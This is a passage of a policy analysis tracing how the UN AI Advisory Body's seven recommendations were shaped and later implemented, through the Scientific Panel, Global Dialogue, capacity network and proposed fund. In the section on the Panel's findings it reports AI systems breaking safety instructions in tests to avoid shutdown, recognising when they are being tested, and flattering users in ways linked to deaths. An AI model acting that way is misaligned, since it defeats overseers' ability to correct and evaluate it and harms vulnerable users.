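The proposed standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate their quality and identify gaps. The main international standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Yet they had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The UN would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and scientists from the panel rather than write more standards itself.

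Some details of this plan resemble Singapore's policies. The exchange could share information about national tools for "self-assessment of compliance with standards", which fairly describes AI Verify. In the section on the capacity network, a footnote names Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority as an example of an agency that has developed sandboxes (controlled settings for testing new technology). Neither detail is in the interim report, so they are weak evidence of He's influence, but the members had also met in Singapore that May and could have learned about such tools from their hosts.

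The standards exchange is harder to connect with him. The interim report already included a function for harmonising standards, and the body held two expert sessions on the subject in May 2024. Businesses complained in the consultations that inconsistent standards raised their costs. Members from large companies, such as Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, had the same interest in standards that work across borders.

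The data framework was the most law-focused of the seven recommendations, but it would not have to produce binding law. A UN agency, such as the commission that drafts model laws for international trade, would start a process to agree on principles for the data used to train AI. The process would also produce common standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The members suggested marketplaces for anonymised data, as well as data trusts, in which trustees control access to a group's data on terms the owners set.

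Ko is the government member most obviously connected with the framework, though his work only partly overlapped with it. His commission had issued guidance on personal data in AI training, and the framework was meant to help align countries' data-protection rules. But much of Ko's work concerned individual rights, while the framework would create no new ones and was mainly meant to make more data available to developers who lacked it.

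The members gave a different origin for the framework. Respondents to the interim report had asked for specific measures to put the third principle, on data governance, into practice, and had complained that the report said too little about how companies obtain training data. Other members also had closer links than Ko to the particular tools. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, had recommended data trusts with Jérôme Pesenti in a 2017 review of the UK's AI industry. Sharad Sharma had promoted "data empowerment", another term in the final report, through the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT. Ko may well have supported or improved the framework, but the case that he originated it is weak.

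He wrote about the final report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo on 2 October 2024. The Advisory Body's slides translate the article's title as a call for the world to "come together" on AI. The title shows that he publicly supported cooperation, but not that he had proposed any of the seven recommendations. The title of Christmann's article in the Süddeutsche Zeitung doesn't identify any contribution to the report's text either.

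### Computing power, skills and money

The capacity development network would connect training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train officials, offer online courses and fellowships, and give researchers access to data and computing power. Because computers are often idle, centres could share them by time slot. The members called this a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory that pools its member states' money and equipment.

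A global fund would help pay for this. It would accept money, computing time, models and data from governments and companies. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, which is less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The fund might pay for small and medium-sized models, for instance to train farmers in their own language, but it would not try to bring poorer countries to the frontier of AI development. Even modest ambitions can be expensive. One company in the global South had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run.

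The members also surveyed more than 120 experts about AI's likely benefits. Among those who answered, 46% expected a major positive effect on the development goals in richer countries within three years, but only 21% expected one in poorer countries. Most experts attributed much of the difference to a lack of infrastructure, computing power and skills. The survey ran from 9 to 21 August 2024, just before the final report was due, so it probably served more to support the proposals than to shape them.

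Both proposals fit Thigo's case for Kenya well. The members wrote that poorer countries needed reliable electricity and internet connections before they could build AI, and Thigo made the same point in 2025. His proposal that neighbouring countries share computing centres resembles the network. But the interim report already mentioned electricity, broadband and a distributed CERN, and Guterres had asked for advice on enablers at the launch. Thigo may have argued for these passages in 2023, or he may equally have taken the ideas from the group.

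Artigas had also told UN News in December 2023 that the body was looking for ways to make data, computing power and digital skills available to all. After publication, she defended the fund to PBS and stressed that donors could contribute in kind. The language on access therefore fits the Spanish co-chair's views as well as the Kenyan member's. The fund is more specific than anything proposed in the interim report, which only asked what financing mechanisms would be needed, but no member is known to have said who suggested it.

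Al-Abdulkarim's connection is even weaker. The members recommended UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI, which supports the ethics recommendation she had helped prepare. But the body also consulted UNESCO, and Ruttkamp-Bloem had worked on the same recommendation.

### The AI office and the dispute over an agency

The seventh recommendation was to create a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The office would support the panel, the dialogue and the other proposals, advise the Secretary-General, and coordinate the many UN agencies that work on AI. Some of its staff would come on loan from those agencies.

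Gill and his staff are a more likely source of the proposal for a new office than any national government. His office already did some of the work the new one would do, he knew how the Secretariat worked, and he had an institutional interest in the result. These facts do not prove that he proposed it.

The office was much weaker than the agency that the terms of reference had allowed the body to propose. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* had asked whether the UN should build new institutions or rely on existing ones to adapt rules that already bind states and companies. In the interim report, the members had wanted "a new organizational structure" with supervisory functions. The Inquirer's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported that by September they had "held back" from proposing a powerful global body.

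Artigas defended this decision two months later. Burleigh (2024), in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency for AI*, reported her argument that existing treaties and organisations already dealt with much of what an agency would do. The World Intellectual Property Organization could handle intellectual property, for example, and a new agency would require a huge reorganisation. The final report adds that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect model because nuclear technology depends on particular materials and states control much of the infrastructure, whereas AI is spread across companies and easier to hide.

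The same report contains a good reply to Artigas. The members wrote that many UN bodies deal with parts of AI, but none deals with it comprehensively. They also warned that states may respond too late if they wait for a serious threat. A future agency could monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that countries met their obligations. States might consider one if developers were close to building uncontrollable AI, if nobody could trace systems back to a responsible person or organisation, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence".

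The disagreement is largely about timing. An agency set up in 2024 would have had no treaty to enforce, but negotiating a treaty takes years, and waiting until the members' thresholds are met might leave very little time to do it. In the body's survey on AI risks, seven in ten experts were concerned or very concerned that harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months, and the members saw urgency in the answers. But fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting in ways that nobody intended, compared with 78% for damage to the reliability of information. The members chose to use the scientific panel and the dialogue to watch for warning signs.

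The final report leaves open the possibility of a global governance organ, which Aranha had raised in October 2023, but does not recommend creating one. Artigas's position prevailed, but her known remarks against an agency date from after publication, so they show that she agreed with the outcome without establishing that she brought it about.

### Military AI

None of the seven recommendations deals with military AI, and the members wanted the AI office to concentrate on civilian uses. In a separate box on security, they wrote that AI should not make decisions to kill, and that states should review new weapons for legality and keep AI systems away from terrorists and criminals. They also noted that 120 countries supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

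Artigas told PBS that the report called for a treaty in 2026 to ban autonomous weapons, and that the place to discuss it was "the Geneva Convention". She was roughly right about the treaty. The final report notes that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for states to finish negotiating one by 2026, and it urges states to follow up. It does not explicitly ask for a complete ban, although it describes relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously as an unlawful use. By "the Geneva Convention" she probably meant the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Geneva Conventions protect people in wartime and are not a negotiating forum.

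The treaty call is the closest match to Viveros's specialism, and it is new in the final report. The interim report had only described autonomous attacks on people as a "red line" and mentioned the existing talks. The test for influence therefore weakly supports the idea that she pressed for the call. But Guterres had already made the same call. The body also held three expert sessions on peace and security in the spring of 2024, more than on any other subject, so Viveros was far from the only person who could have raised it.

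## What governments built from the recommendations

Governments took up two of the seven recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted three days after the final report came out. In paragraph 56, they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Three days is too short to negotiate a text among 193 countries, so the diplomats must have worked from the interim report, the Advisory Body's briefings or ideas already in circulation.

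Governments were more cautious about the other recommendations, as the slides of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI show. In paragraph 63 they asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI skills and equipment in poorer countries, "taking into account" the proposed fund, but they did not agree to set one up. In paragraph 72 they asked for a plan for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work, but did not mention one devoted to AI. They also urged standards organisations to work together on AI, and countries to cooperate on more representative data sets.

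### Negotiating resolution 79/325

The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue for later. In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the negotiations, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported that a June 2025 draft limited both bodies to non-military AI. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

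Spain's role as a facilitator was probably not a continuation of Artigas's work, since she had left the Spanish government almost a year before the appointment. Facilitators also have little room for a national agenda because they have to find wording that every country can accept. Costa Rica, which was also a facilitator, had no government member on the Advisory Body.

The hardest argument was about the panel's independence from governments. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

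The government members' countries were formally on both sides of this dispute. Spain and Germany belong to the EU, which told the Assembly that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc. A country may disagree with its bloc, but the nine governments did not leave the Advisory Body with a shared position.

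### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is close to what the Advisory Body proposed. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members review existing research and write one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

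Governments dropped the quarterly digests on the development goals and the separate special reports on new risks. The Panel may instead write "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. Its September 2026 brief on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is the kind of ad hoc report the Advisory Body had wanted. The Panel's secretariat has only existing UN resources and voluntary donations to work with. The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms, so neither is as permanent as the IPCC.

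More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. None of the nine government members is among them. Seven of the nine countries have a national on the Panel, including Germany, which has two. Kenya and Saudi Arabia have none.

Appointing these people was more contentious than creating the Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reported that the United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including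 a state-owned bank. Mexico praised the balance of the list and regretted the vote. South Korea joined an EU statement that welcomed the Panel.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition between countries.

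This is wrong about the two bodies' powers, since neither can make rules and the Panel cannot even recommend policies. It is more reasonable as a worry about where they might lead, because the organisers of the second Dialogue have to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The timing is odd, though, because the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, at a meeting where it demanded a vote on a different text.

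### How independent the Panel is

The interim report had suggested the IPCC as a model. Governments help choose the questions the IPCC studies, and they approve its summaries for policymakers, so a full cycle takes six or seven years. The Panel has no such approval stage and reports every year. Oweke pointed out for the Council on Foreign Relations that this speed means less review, and that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

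Nearly everyone in the negotiations wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Excluding them all would have been difficult because companies employ many of the researchers who know the most capable models best. However, the Panel relies heavily on disclosure to manage their conflicts of interest.

Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role in the Panel. According to Oweke, they did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of Gill's old office, and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. But Gill and his office coordinate the secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The UN describes this as a supporting role and says nobody in the UN reviews or approves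 the Panel's findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prefaced its first report with a disclaimer that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with it. The same odd phrase appears in the Advisory Body's final report and was presumably copied from there. Gill's office served both bodies, so the continuity between them may owe more to UN staff than to the government members.

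The General Assembly did not settle how the Panel should draft its reports or handle disagreement. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on these procedures and publish them.

### What the Panel found

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

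Its main finding is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. The members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China another 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to do their own assessments of the most capable models.

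The members also describe benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The harms they list are sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, and chatbots that flatter users and reinforce false beliefs, which they link to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Policymakers face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful.

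Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI take loss of control more seriously than most of the experts in the Advisory Body's 2024 survey did. The Panel warns that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It adds that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

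The Advisory Body named uncontrollable AI as one possible reason to create an international agency. The Panel can supply evidence about uncontrollable AI, but its mandate does not allow it to say that it is time to create an agency.

### The Global Dialogue

Governments changed the Dialogue more than the Panel. The Dialogue meets once a year, rather than twice as recommended, for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It covers seven subjects, including safety, human rights, open-source AI and the interoperability of national rules. Reporting serious AI incidents is not one of the seven, although Lennon's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* still described it as a purpose of the Dialogue just before the launch on 25 September 2025.

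The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He cannot have meant this literally, because all UN members could take part in negotiating the Compact. But the figure is close to the Advisory Body's count of 118 countries missing from other forums.

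Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained in Geneva that discussions of AI governance were concentrated there, ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reported. The meetings will alternate between Geneva and New York, which will not do much to address her complaint.

The meeting's only joint product was a summary that the co-chairs published in September. They saw "emerging convergence" on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

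- AI holds great promise, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and data still decide who benefits.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could have agreed to these points in 2023. The co-chairs admitted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting brought many more countries into the discussion but did not produce a decision, and the resolution had not called for one.

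The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold negotiations between governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact in September 2027. The American position is likely to make even a short text difficult to agree on.

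### The network that Kenya and Saudi Arabia started

A former government member's later work is easiest to see in the capacity development network. On 23 September 2025, Kenya and Saudi Arabia held an event in New York to propose a UN-supported network of AI training centres, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. Thigo spoke there as Kenya's special envoy. China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago were among the other governments that offered to explore setting up centres.

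By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions. At a session in New Delhi that month, Abdurrahman Habib, who leads a Saudi AI ethics centre under UNESCO's patronage, credited Kenya and "especially Philip" with helping to organise the first meeting (transcript in Digital Watch, *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, 2026). On the same panel, Ndiaye, the Senegalese member of the Advisory Body, presented the network as a companion to the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. He argued that countries would need to understand AI before they could contribute much to either.

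According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026), representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026. That account emphasises the role of a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, while the Saudi newspaper Okaz describes the network as the result of cooperation between Saudi institutions and Kenya. Both accounts are promotional, but Habib's remark about Thigo is more convincing because he was sharing credit with another country's official who was not present.

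This is good evidence that Thigo helped build the network, but it has little bearing on who first suggested it inside the Advisory Body. An official would want to carry out the idea whether they had argued for it in 2024 or simply found it useful for Kenya.

The network is also more modest than the "distributed-CERN" in the final report. The centres plan to run training programmes, share knowledge and promote open computing infrastructure, all of which cost far less than sharing computers. In November 2026, participants at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, were still calling for regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

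### A fund without money

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General Guterres answered the request in paragraph 63 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help the least prepared countries reach a basic level of skills, computing power and data over two to four years. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, roughly in line with the Advisory Body's estimate.

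The report divides countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and hardly any AI experts to those that develop leading models. Private investors have little reason to lend to countries in the lowest two tiers, so the fund would start there. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, that donors issue bonds against future pledges, as they have done for vaccines, and that creditors cancel debt in return for spending on AI. Each of these ideas depends on someone volunteering to pay.

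In February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund, an amount he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, and he leaves office at the end of December. Governments have been much more willing to create low-cost forums than to pay for AI in other countries.

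### The office, standards and data

The AI office that the Advisory Body recommended became part of the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers digital technology in general but does much of what the Advisory Body had wanted the AI office to do. It coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and it led the work on the financing report and supported the network. It runs the Dialogue jointly with Guterres's office, the ITU and UNESCO.

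This arrangement may not fix the fragmentation the Advisory Body had complained about. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own position. The office has to share its main tasks with two of those agencies, so it is not well placed to discipline them.

In the Compact, governments did the least on standards and data. They left AI standards to existing standards organisations and did not create the standards exchange that the Advisory Body had proposed. They encouraged cooperation on data but started no process to agree on principles for training data. Resolution 79/325 adds only the promotion of open data as a subject for the Dialogue.

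### The nine countries at the UN since 2024

Al Olama was still the UAE's minister for AI when he spoke at the opening of the Geneva Dialogue. He said that AI had to be accessible to "the many" to avoid becoming tyrannical, and that its infrastructure should spread throughout the world. According to The National, he also called for an independent judiciary, whose remit is unclear, so that institutions like the UN could shape the future of AI. In October 2023, however, he had called the global discussion on AI governance "a non-starter". If his views changed, he may have had less influence on the Advisory Body during his year there than it had on him.

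Singapore sent a different minister to the Dialogue's launch. Teo (2025), in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, welcomed the Dialogue and the report on financing. She also announced the Singapore Digital Gateway, which would share the country's frameworks and digital tools with others. This fits Singapore's established preference for practical guidance and voluntary testing, but it is not new evidence of what He had argued for.

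Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, was due to speak at the same launch, and Spain later offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Brazil nominated two universities to the capacity network. Several of the nine governments have therefore put diplomatic effort into the new bodies. All of this came after the final report, and governments with no member on the Advisory Body, such as Costa Rica, Estonia and El Salvador, did just as much.

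The harder functions that the Advisory Body set aside in 2024 have also come up again. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Guterres, in Bridgetown, called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted the framework within a year. The interim report had allowed three years for setting up verification and enforcement, and no government has yet agreed to either at the UN.

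The table shows how far each recommendation had come by December 2026.

| Recommended | Adopted | Changed | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Panel of 40 experts; preliminary report in July 2026 | Optional briefs in place of quarterly digests and special reports | First comprehensive report, due in 2027 |
| Policy dialogue | Global Dialogue; first full meeting in July 2026 | One meeting a year, not two | Agreed common understandings; incident reporting as a set task |
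| Standards exchange | Call for standards organisations to cooperate | Work left to those organisations | No exchange created by the Compact or resolution 79/325 |
| Capacity network | UN-supported network of centres, launched in July 2026 | Begun by Kenya and Saudi Arabia; mainly training and shared knowledge | Regional pools of computing power |
| Global fund | Request for financing options; report in July 2025 | $1–3 billion to start, in place of a yearly estimate | The fund itself |
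| Data framework | Call for cooperation on data sets | Encouragement only | No process on principles for training data in the Compact's AI clauses or resolution 79/325 |
| AI office | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Covers all digital technology; shares tasks with other agencies | A separate office for AI |
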